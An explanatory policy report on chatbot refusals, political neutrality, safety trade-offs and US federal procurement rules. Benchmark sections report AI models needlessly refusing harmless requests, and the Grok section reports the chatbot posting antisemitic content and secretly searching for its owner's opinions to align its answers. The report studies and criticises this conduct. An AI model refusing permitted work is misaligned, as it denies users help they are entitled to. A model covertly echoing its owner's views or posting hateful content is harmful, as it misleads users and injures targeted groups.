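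Meta did not publish the questions, their number, or the actual rate of politically leaning answers. It also gave no earlier figure for unequal refusals, so the size of that improvement is unknown.

A fall in unequal refusals is partly a result of refusing less often. Suppose a test contains 100 matched pairs, or 200 requests. A model that refuses 7% of the requests produces 14 refusals, and if each falls in a different pair, 14 pairs are unequal. At 2%, there are four refusals and at most four unequal pairs, however partisan the model is. A model that never refuses would score zero but could still write a far better essay for one party than for the other. Counting refusals would miss that difference, though Meta's measure of political lean might detect it.

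Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that refusals help make a model usable by many people, and that he did not see why Meta would advertise having fewer (*Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025). Meta's figures do not separate harmless requests from those a model should decline, so they cannot show whether having fewer refusals is an improvement.

404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* criticised Meta for focusing its announcement on a lean to the left, when a large body of research has found that AI systems discriminate by race, gender and nationality. Meta blamed the lean on the text available on the internet. Ceron and colleagues' results only partly support this explanation, because the imbalance they found was greater in the post-training data, over which developers have more control.

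### Did political pressure cause the change?

Both releases followed Trump's return to office, but the timing is only limited evidence that they were a response to him.

| Date | Pressure | Change by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Users complain about Gemini's pictures | Google stops generating images of people |
| March 2024 | | Anthropic launches Claude 3 and advertises fewer unnecessary refusals |
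| May 2024 | | OpenAI publishes the first Model Spec |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | |
| 12 February 2025 | | OpenAI revises the Model Spec |
| 13 March 2025 | House committee's letters | |
| 5 April 2025 | | Meta releases Llama 4 |
| 9 July 2025 | Missouri's letters | |

Missouri's letters came too late to explain any of these changes. The House letters preceded Llama 4 by 23 days, which is very little time to retrain and test a model but enough to decide which results to advertise. OpenAI published its revision 20 days after the executive order, but work on it almost certainly began before Trump took office. By the time it was published, about 1,000 people had reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies, and OpenAI had used some of what it learned.

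But companies can act before politicians pressure them. In December 2024, the month after Trump won the election, Platformer predicted that Republicans in Congress would demand "neutrality" from chatbots. Executives at OpenAI and Meta could make the same forecast. In Platformer's view, Meta had also yielded to politicians before, when it stopped fact-checking political speech after they complained. Politicians can influence companies this way without sending an order or letter, so the absence of a formal demand for fewer refusals is only weak evidence that they had no influence.

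User complaints are a simpler explanation for the general move toward fewer refusals. A needless refusal annoys someone who wants help with a crime novel or a medical question as much as it annoys someone who asks about taxes. OpenAI was already trying to make refusals shorter and less preachy in the first version of its Model Spec, in May 2024, and it cited feedback on that version when it revised the document. Google acted on the Gemini pictures within days of the complaints, before the March 2025 letters or any of the executive orders.

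Competition may also have led companies to reduce refusals, but its effect is harder to separate from that of politics. Axios noted that Meta and xAI both promoted their models as willing to answer questions that others refuse. Meta's comparison of its model with Grok could equally have been meant to appeal to customers who were tired of refusals or to the administration, where Grok's owner, Elon Musk, was then working.

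Better training methods probably account for part of the fall in refusals, because a model that can tell a dangerous request from one that merely sounds dangerous can refuse less often. Meta also changed its post-training for Llama 4, discarding more than half of its example conversations as too easy, because too much imitation of examples can "over-constrain the model". It described the benefits for reasoning, coding and mathematics, but models learn many of their refusals from such examples, so fewer refusals could have been a side effect. Training methods cannot explain why OpenAI wrote a rule against avoiding controversial topics, or why Meta chose to measure refusals on political ones, since those were policy decisions. OpenAI has since defended its general approach on principle, arguing that it would otherwise have to judge morality for its users on a very broad scale.

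Developers were probably moving towards fewer refusals for commercial reasons by the spring of 2024, and politics then influenced which topics they emphasised and how they presented the results. The best evidence of political influence is the misgendering example and Meta's focus on left-leaning bias alone. A breakdown of refusals by subject would be a stronger test. If political pressure was the main cause, refusals should have fallen much further on partisan topics than on medicine or fiction, but neither company's announcement included the figures needed to check this.

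## What fewer refusals gain and cost in safety, 2024 to 2026

Meta's refusal figures for Llama 4 did not show whether the requests the model had begun to answer were harmless. Any demand for fewer refusals raises the same question. A model has to reply before anyone knows what the user will do with the answer, and a rule that blocks more dangerous requests usually blocks more harmless ones too.

### Refusal as a threshold

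Suppose a chatbot scores each request for how dangerous it looks and refuses everything above a cut-off. Filters that run separately from the language model often work this way. The model itself has no single cut-off, but the example still helps explain what happens when a government asks for fewer refusals. The numbers in this example are invented.

A company receives 1,000,000 requests on sensitive subjects, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful. A strict filter stops 95% of the harmful requests and refuses 8% of the harmless ones. A loose filter stops 80% and refuses 1%.

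| | Strict filter | Loose filter | Effect of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 250 | 1,000 | 750 more |
| Harmless requests refused | 79,600 | 9,950 | 69,650 fewer |

Under the strict filter, about 94% of refusals go to people who asked for something harmless. That doesn't make the filter bad, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, and even a modest error rate among them produces many refusals. Each complaint about a needless refusal may be justified, but the complaints together are little evidence of whether the company chose the wrong filter.

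The loose filter spares about 93 harmless requests for each additional harmful answer. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad the harmful answers are. Count the cost of one needless refusal as 1, so that loosening the filter saves 69,650:

| If the harmful answers are | Cost of each one | Cost of 750 more | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting messages | 10 | 7,500 | Loose |
| Convincing scam emails | 500 | 375,000 | Strict |
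| Usable help with a biological weapon | 1,000,000 | 750,000,000 | Strict |

The share of requests that are harmful, *p*, matters as much as the severity of the harm. Loosening the filter avoids refusing 7% of the harmless requests but lets through another 15% of the harmful ones, so the strict filter is better only if a harmful answer is worse than 0.07(1 − *p*) / (0.15*p*) needless refusals. That threshold is about 93 if 0.5% of requests are harmful, 930 if 0.05% are, and 9 if 5% are. The looser filter could therefore suit questions about tax policy and be badly wrong for questions about malware.

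Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and the example simplifies them. A needless refusal annoys a novelist, but it may do much more harm when a nurse asks about an overdose. Some harmful answers contain nothing that a library wouldn't provide. Still, the arithmetic shows that a demand for fewer refusals can't be judged without knowing which subject it covers.

A chatbot can err by refusing harmless requests or by answering harmful ones. Changing only how readily it refuses reduces one error but increases the other, while a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both. The refusal rate can fall in either case, so a useful test has to count both errors.

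### Counting both errors

The early benchmarks focused on needless refusals. *XSTest* (2023) used safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and traced the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models reacted to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 told users that asking how to blow up a balloon was not meaningful. *OR-Bench* (2024) generated such prompts automatically. It counts a refusal as needless if the model could have given a safe and plausible answer, for example when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

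Some safety scales, by contrast, don't penalize unnecessary refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a comparison of eight model releases, uses a harmfulness scale that puts refusals in the least harmful category, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The comparison found that newer GPT and Claude models refused by default substantially less than their predecessors.

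Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 models that anyone can download, using four benchmarks and more than 7 million replies. Two of the 21 models also served as judges, and classed each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. The results on OR-Bench for five of the models were:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
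|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Llama and DeepSeek look like the strict and loose filters of the example. But Qwen did better than Llama on both errors, so Llama's extra refusals did not make it safer than Qwen. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two errors was almost zero (−0.03).

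There may still be a trade-off within each model. Models differ greatly in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and those differences can hide it when models are compared. The models tested are also mostly small and, by the standards of late 2026, old. The figures for unsafe answers varied a good deal depending on which model judged them, but those for needless refusals did not.

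A cleaner comparison varies only how cautious a single model is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 comes close, because it reports results for the model on its own and in the Claude app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The test covers 16 subjects in seven languages.

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests: bare model | In the app | Harmless requests refused: bare model | In the app |
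|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

All four models became safer and refused more, which is consistent with the threshold picture. The increase in needless refusals was small. With the hypothetical mixture of 5,000 harmful and 995,000 harmless requests, Fable 5.1's system prompt would prevent 243 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or 14 for each harmful answer prevented. Anthropic grades strictly, and counted many replies as harmful because they gave practical detail, even though they discouraged the user from going ahead. The 94.67% figure therefore probably makes the model without its system prompt look more dangerous than it is.

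These near-zero refusal rates do not hold for every subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research and found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. That part of the test had only 12 prompts, each tried five times, but the gap between these rates and Anthropic's own figures is far too large to be due to chance. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro each refused 0.6% of the whole set, which included riskier prompts. Nova Pro's rate rose to 86.7% under one alternative framing of the same material, so any single percentage is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

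Filters outside the model add refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that the product refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35% of the tasks, and an older Claude model took over. These results are consistent with Anthropic's low figures, since the company runs its standard tests without the filters that customers encounter.

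### Judging the answer instead of the request

Deciding from the request alone whether to answer or refuse works badly when a student and an arsonist could ask the same question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the training of GPT-5 to address this problem. Its opening example is a question about pyrotechnics, put to the earlier OpenAI model o3 in two wordings that asked for exactly the same information. o3 gave full technical details in reply to one and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more malicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's intent, but a single message is often poor evidence of intent.

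The new method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, judges the reply. The model first learns from examples to choose between three responses: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the operational detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them to get the reward:

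*r* = *h* × *s*

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. In an invented example, a detailed and dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous part scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards that kind of answer. A refusal can also score well if it offers useful alternatives, because the helpfulness score covers the user's underlying goals as well as the literal request.

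OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test is now whether the reply would make a crime materially easier, rather than whether the user wants advice or instructions for one, so the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. The model should still refuse if the user announces an intention to hurt someone, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in the safety method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which is a less fair comparison because those models differ in many other respects. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

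| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched versions: replies rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched versions: reply judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: replies rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: reply judged the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

An automated grader scored replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. Here GPT-5's safety gains over o3 were larger, at 9 percentage points where the user's intent was unclear and 10 where it was malicious. GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

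Good evidence shows that the method improves on a bare refusal, although OpenAI was testing its own method. Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the scale scores refusals. A flat refusal scores 1 out of 4, and a reply that gives only safety education scores 2. The matched model's helpfulness improved most, by more than one point, on malicious requests, where a politer and more informative refusal is enough to raise the score. The model did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think most of the failures were minor.

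Later work has gone in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't try to change which requests a model refuses, but tries to make its refusals include explanations and alternatives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and answers legitimate ones more helpfully, with fewer judgmental caveats. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from cases that its existing models had handled poorly, so error rates on it are much higher than in ordinary use.

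Safe completions make refusals hard to regulate, because a general answer that leaves out the dangerous part still refuses part of the request. Counting such answers as refusals would discourage the method that has done most to reduce the harm of refusing, but if a rule ignored them, a developer could answer political questions with evasive generalities and report a refusal rate of zero. OpenAI's study covered four categories (illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive personal information) but not politics, so it doesn't show whether partial answers would treat both parties alike.

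### Grok in July 2025 and January 2026

Elon Musk's xAI tried a quicker way to make its chatbot, Grok, less cautious, by changing its instructions. Grok also replies to users publicly from an account on X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend of 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

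xAI's own account of the failure begins a few days later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, in the statement that The Post Millennial quotes, an update to code upstream of the bot unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that they included the words "You tell it like it is". By xAI's account, the old code also made Grok susceptible to posts already on X, including extremist ones.

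On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI froze the account that evening and deleted many of the posts, though users could still talk to Grok privately. xAI removed the old code and reorganised the system around it, and apologised late that Friday.

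xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was less sure that instructions were the whole problem. Before xAI had published its explanation, she predicted that a proper fix would probably need retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" (Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*).

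A week after the posts, xAI disclosed two more problems in the newly released Grok 4, in an explanation quoted by Willison (2025). When asked for its surname, Grok searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. When asked what it thought about something, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that its answer would match. xAI changed the prompts again. The second fault is arguably worse for political neutrality, because a user would have had no reason to suspect that Grok was looking up its owner's opinions.

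The episode is good evidence that an instruction to be less cautious can affect a model's answers much more broadly than its writers intended. People use "politically incorrect" to describe both unwelcome statistics and racial slurs, and a model trained on people's writing learns both uses. A prompt change also reaches all users at once, whereas retraining takes long enough for a company to test the result before users see it.

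Grok's failure does not show that reducing refusals leads to extremism, because OpenAI and Meta had both loosened their models earlier that year without a comparable failure. The changes to Grok's instructions also altered several things at once. xAI blamed only the old code, but the published prompt had gained a similar line days earlier, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The failure was not mainly about refusals. Grok could go wrong without being asked for anything forbidden, and it would have scored very well on 8 July on a test that counted fewer refusals as better.

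Grok's next large failure had little to do with politics. In January 2026, X users had it turn photographs of real people, most of them women and some of them minors, into sexualised images, which appeared in public replies. xAI restricted the feature in stages after regulators in several countries objected. Grok's default was too permissive for requests that harm people who never used the chatbot. In the threshold example, each such answer would count as a very serious harm, and the benefit of allowing harmless photo edits would have to be enormous to outweigh it.

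### Can politics be loosened alone?

The threshold example gives a reason to set the cut-off separately for each subject. Few questions about politics are dangerous, and most bad answers to them do limited damage, so a loose setting makes sense. The opposite holds for biological weapons. Developers already work roughly like this. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared how often a large group of models declined requests in different categories:

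| Category | Requests declined, all models together |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes | about 95% |
| Sex-related crimes | about 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | about 91% |
| Specialised advice | 47% |

Even a single company can apply different restrictions to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters on biology and cybersecurity, but organisations need approval to use Mythos, which has looser ones. Earlier, in July 2026, Anthropic loosened a single filter for Claude Opus 5 so that it could look for flaws in source code, which helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often look. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged the user as a possible high risk.

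Political refusals can fall while these filters stay in place. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, without a system prompt, refused 2.1% of political prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5, and treated the two sides more evenly. Fable 5.1, the same model, kept cybersecurity filters so broad that Anthropic expects them to block some harmless work. The model refused none of 300 harmless requests about elections and nearly all of 300 harmful ones. When testers asked for help with a deceptive social-media campaign, it wrote the legitimate messages but refused to help disguise the accounts as independent people.

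In the same release, however, Mythos 5.1's rate of safe replies to harmful requests fell to 94.7%, from 97.1% for Mythos 5. In long conversations it did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, but not measurably worse on suicide and self-harm. The falls in political refusals and in safety may be unrelated, but they are also consistent with the model becoming less cautious in general. Anthropic's system prompt closed most of the gap, which suggests that a developer can make a model less cautious and then restore caution where it matters, if it has identified where caution is needed.

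Other evidence also suggests that a model's tendency to refuse extends across subjects. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal habits were more alike within a family of models than between families, even across several generations, probably because each developer reuses its post-training methods. Many of the needless refusals concerned persuasion or political disagreement. Llama-3-8B would not help plan a website for debate about free speech, and when a user said they were proud to be Jewish, it replied by refusing to discriminate. Both seem to be cases of the old lexical problem, in which caution about hate or manipulation extends to ordinary political speech. Better judgement about hate would fix these errors, while a rule about politics might only hide them.

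Persuasion is a harder case, because people disagree about whether there is any harm to prevent. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write arguments containing a rhetorical fallacy. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47.3% of the requests and Grok 4.3 refused 0.1%. When Claude complied, it nearly always labelled the fallacy or added a warning, while Grok complied without either 68.9% of the time. A debating teacher would prefer Grok's behaviour, while someone worried about propaganda would prefer Claude's. Claude and GPT-5.5 tended to refuse the same requests, and their refusals varied more with how a request was framed than with its subject.

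Weapons and self-harm are therefore fairly easy to separate from politics. Left and right broadly agree that a chatbot should not help with a nerve agent or encourage a suicide, and a developer can test for both without taking a political position. Harassment and hate are much harder to separate. What some people consider harassment, others consider a blunt opinion about immigration or gender, and moving the cut-off for hateful content changes what the model will write for one side more than for the other. Making the model more accurate will not remove this trade-off, because people disagree about what counts as an error.

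### Officials who want more refusals

While some American officials pressed companies over biased answers and refusals, others wanted chatbots to refuse more. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Google, xAI and other AI companies after Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. They warned that they would hold companies accountable for knowingly harming children. In September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the safety of young users after the suicide of a California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT.

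Those demands concern sexual content, self-harm and emotional dependence, while Missouri's letters of July 2025 concerned a ranking of presidents. A company can satisfy both by answering political questions and restricting sexual conversations with minors. A blanket ban on refusals, such as the one in the first draft of the 2026 federal contract terms, would prevent this unless it made exceptions.

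OpenAI has moved towards separate, stricter limits for teenagers. It published its first dedicated tests for users under 18 with an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it built the limits into post-training and applies them to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. For example, the model should not engage them in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor in all six areas tested, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

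With age prediction, the company must also set a threshold for how sure it has to be that a user is an adult. If it treats doubtful cases as adults, some teenagers will get the adult chatbot. Treating them all as children gives many adults the teenagers' version, which refuses to help an adult with a novel about an eating disorder because the company misjudged their age.

Low rates of needless refusals have most often accompanied worse safety results in conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported very few needless refusals for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but also some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it addressed mainly by updating the Claude app's system prompt. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticizes Anthropic for disclosing the decline quietly beneath a reassuring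 headline and says OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable regressions.

A fix in the system prompt also protects only the people who use that product. In Anthropic's test of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 94% of the time in the app and 60% (with a margin of 14 points) without the system prompt. Anthropic limits its app to adults, but other businesses that build on the model are allowed to serve teenagers with extra safeguards. Anthropic can only encourage these businesses to write comparable instructions about self-harm.

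Some questions from minors are also political. A 15-year-old may ask about abortion, contraception or changing gender, and officials in different states will disagree about whether a full answer helps or harms the child. A refusal could satisfy one attorney general who wants children protected and look like censorship to another. Giving the model the user's age doesn't resolve that disagreement.

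## July to December 2025: neutrality becomes a condition of federal purchases

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), begins with three examples of bias. One model, apparently Gemini in February 2024, changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and a third told a user not to misgender anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. None of these examples involves a party, a candidate or an election. Two involve pictures, although the order's principles apply only to models that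 write text. Under the order, the budget office is to advise agencies on whether to extend the principles to other models.

Trump also writes that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately, but must not buy models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. Some of his supporters hoped to change the private market anyway. A City Journal writer who helped David Sacks, then Trump's "AI czar", define "woke AI" argues that the federal government is such a large customer that its contract terms will shape the whole industry.

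That depends on whether companies build separate versions for the government. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, thinks they could, by fine-tuning one base model differently for different customers. The Brennan Center, in *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), predicts instead that a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change will get much the same answer as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency. They could both be right, because a separate system prompt for federal customers costs almost nothing, but a company that had to repeat its post-training might prefer to sell everyone the same model.

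### The phrases that decide its reach

Truth-seeking is close to the standard of being accurate wherever that leads. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and express uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the requirement on uncertainty is the most valuable. He would replace "objectivity", which Trump also demands, with something easier to check, such as openness about sources.

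The neutrality principle has one sentence about models and another about developers. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Here is how the sentence about developers would probably apply to some hypothetical cases:

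| Case | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A model leans left because its raw training text did | Allowed, since nobody encoded the lean intentionally |
| A developer secretly tells its raters to prefer progressive answers | Forbidden |
| A developer gives raters the same instruction and publishes it | Allowed, if users can easily find it |
| A user asks for a one-sided essay | Allowed, since the user prompted it |
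| A business deploys a model with a hidden instruction to oppose affirmative action | Unclear, since the business is not the developer |

The word "intentionally" narrows the rule considerably. Rozenshtein reads it as aimed at post-training and not at values a model absorbs from its raw training text, in which Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Intent is also hard to prove from a model's answers. If raters mark down praise for Trump without being told to, the developer ends up with a biased model but has not clearly broken the rule. The wording doesn't settle whether the developer breaks the rule if it later finds the bias in its own tests and doesn't correct it.

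The phrase "readily accessible" raises a different problem, because the end user may be an agency employee or a member of the public. An employee who knows which model the agency bought can look up its published system prompt, but a member of the public asking the agency's chatbot about a loan may not know which company's model it uses.

Trump told the budget office to let vendors meet the duty to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". He also told it to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Rozenshtein calls this a low bar because Anthropic and xAI already posted their system prompts online. In The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group,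 argues that the order does not prohibit an ideological agenda and only makes companies disclose how they intentionally guide a model.

Chilson's reading fits the sentence about developers, but it fits the sentence about models less well because that sentence has no exception for disclosure. If a company disclosed that its model favoured trade unions in every answer about labour policy, an agency could still decide that the model was not a neutral tool and refuse to buy it.

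Neither principle limits refusals. A model that declined every political question, whichever side asked, would probably comply with the neutrality principle, even though one of Trump's examples of bias is a refusal.

### Neutrality with one named dogma

Trump's broad description of DEI covers distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating on the basis of either, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias and systemic racism. He does not name any conservative dogma. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one".

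Critics therefore see a demand for conformity. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, expects companies to be pressured to adopt the administration's views on subjects such as transgender people and climate change while calling the result neutral. The Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios that neutrality is an "impossible, vague standard" that officials could use for their own ideological ends. The R Street Institute, a think tank on the free-market right, calls neutrality a worthy aspiration but doubts that a government can turn it into concrete rules that are easy to enforce.

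According to the defence in City Journal, every AI company chooses values for its model, whether or not it publishes them. On this view, companies remain free to choose and the government is free not to buy, and Trump named DEI because it was the bias that models had. Gemini's pictures and the leftward balance of the training text give that explanation some support. Chilson adds that the order is the opposite of China's rules because it does not tell companies which outputs to produce or withhold.

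These two defenders disagree about what Trump ordered. The City Journal writer reads the list of DEI concepts as a list of things a federal model may not incorporate, while Chilson sees little more than a disclosure rule. The order's structure supports Chilson's reading, because Trump put the list in the opening statement of purpose and did not include DEI among the formal definitions. Rozenshtein calls the later reference to DEI "gratuitous". He finds the neutrality principle reasonable if it means only that a model should not volunteer firm opinions on contested issues without making clear that it is doing so.

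The difference would matter if an agency employee asked a chatbot whether employers treat identical job applications differently based on the applicant's apparent race. Truth-seeking requires the model to report what experiments have found, including any discrimination. An official who regarded systemic racism as a forbidden concept could mark the same answer as biased.

Officials' treatment of Grok, a model whose faults are not progressive, is one test of the critics' charge. Trump signed the order 15 days after Grok praised Hitler, and left Grok out of his examples. xAI had recently won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, as had Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A coalition of civil society groups later warned the budget office that buying Grok would violate the order, according to an article in Lawfare by a member of one of the groups. The Defense Department contract doesn't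 prove a double standard, because xAI said it had fixed the fault and the order's contract terms were not yet in force. But the order names only one side's dogma, so vendors have good reason to expect closer scrutiny of progressive answers than of conservative ones.

That expectation could lead to more refusals. The Brennan Center suggests that vendors might block questions about DEI or climate change, or steer the answers, which would be harder for users to notice. It says companies might also change only how they describe their models. OpenAI's first reaction was closer to the last of these. The day after the signing, the company told reporters that its existing work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order.

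### The budget office's memo

The Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to turn the order into instructions for agencies, and took 141. On 11 December its director issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* notes that the memo uses "woke" only in the title of Trump's order, and that the rest reads like guidance for any high-risk contract. Vought cannot amend the order, but contracting officers work from his memo.

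Whenever an agency invites bids for a large language model, it must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training, the known risks and the benchmark scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

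Many developers already make at least some of this information public, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), advice to contractors from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for "enhanced" transparency. Vought's list of what it can request includes the types of output that the vendor's filters restrict, and the system prompts that guide the model when reliable information is incomplete or open to interpretation. It also includes the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. The agency can also ask about any change that the vendor made to comply with a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which covers American states such as California as well as foreign governments such as China's.

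Vought sets no numerical test of bias. China's standard gives providers fixed refusal thresholds, but American vendors have no set limit on the gap between left and right. The omission seems deliberate and is consistent with Trump's instruction to avoid "over-prescription". A single pass mark would also suit some products badly. Vought observes that neutrality probably matters less than truth-seeking in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. But without a fixed threshold, two agencies can look at the same results and disagree about whether the model complies.

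The penalties are more definite. Agencies should label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Trump's order gives the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, so one biased answer is not enough to end a contract. If the agency then terminates, the vendor pays the cost of removing the system. Crowell & Moring warns of other risks, including protests from rival bidders, exclusion from federal contracts, and liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment.

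The memo exempts national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration and models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence, though the agency should check these models before use. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give their staff a way to report violations. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

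### One vendor's refusal policy

A hypothetical small company, Alder, offers a federal agency a chatbot to answer the public's questions about business loans. Alder licenses the model from a large developer. Alder adds a system prompt telling the model to decline questions about politicians, and a filter that blocks replies that score high for hateful content.

Alder first submits the four minimum items. The developer's acceptable use policy lists the uses the developer forbids, and its system card may give refusal rates, but Vought does not require them. Alder's own instruction and filter may not appear in these documents. An agency that asked for nothing more could buy the chatbot without learning that it refuses to answer questions about politicians.

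The agency asks for enhanced transparency because the chatbot will serve the public. Alder must therefore disclose its system prompt, the types of reply that its filter restricts and any other controls it has added to the developer's model. Alder may be unable to explain how the developer trained the model to refuse. Vought tells agencies to consider that a reseller's information depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

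Alder also gives the agency the results of a test with 200 paired prompts. In six pairs, or 3%, the chatbot answered one side and refused the other. The agency has no official figure to compare this with. If three of the refused requests were conservative and three progressive, the agency might reasonably ignore the refusals. If all six were on the same side, it should look more closely, because that would happen in only about one in 32 such tests if each refusal were equally likely to fall on either side. But Alder chose the pairs, and another 200 might have given a different result.

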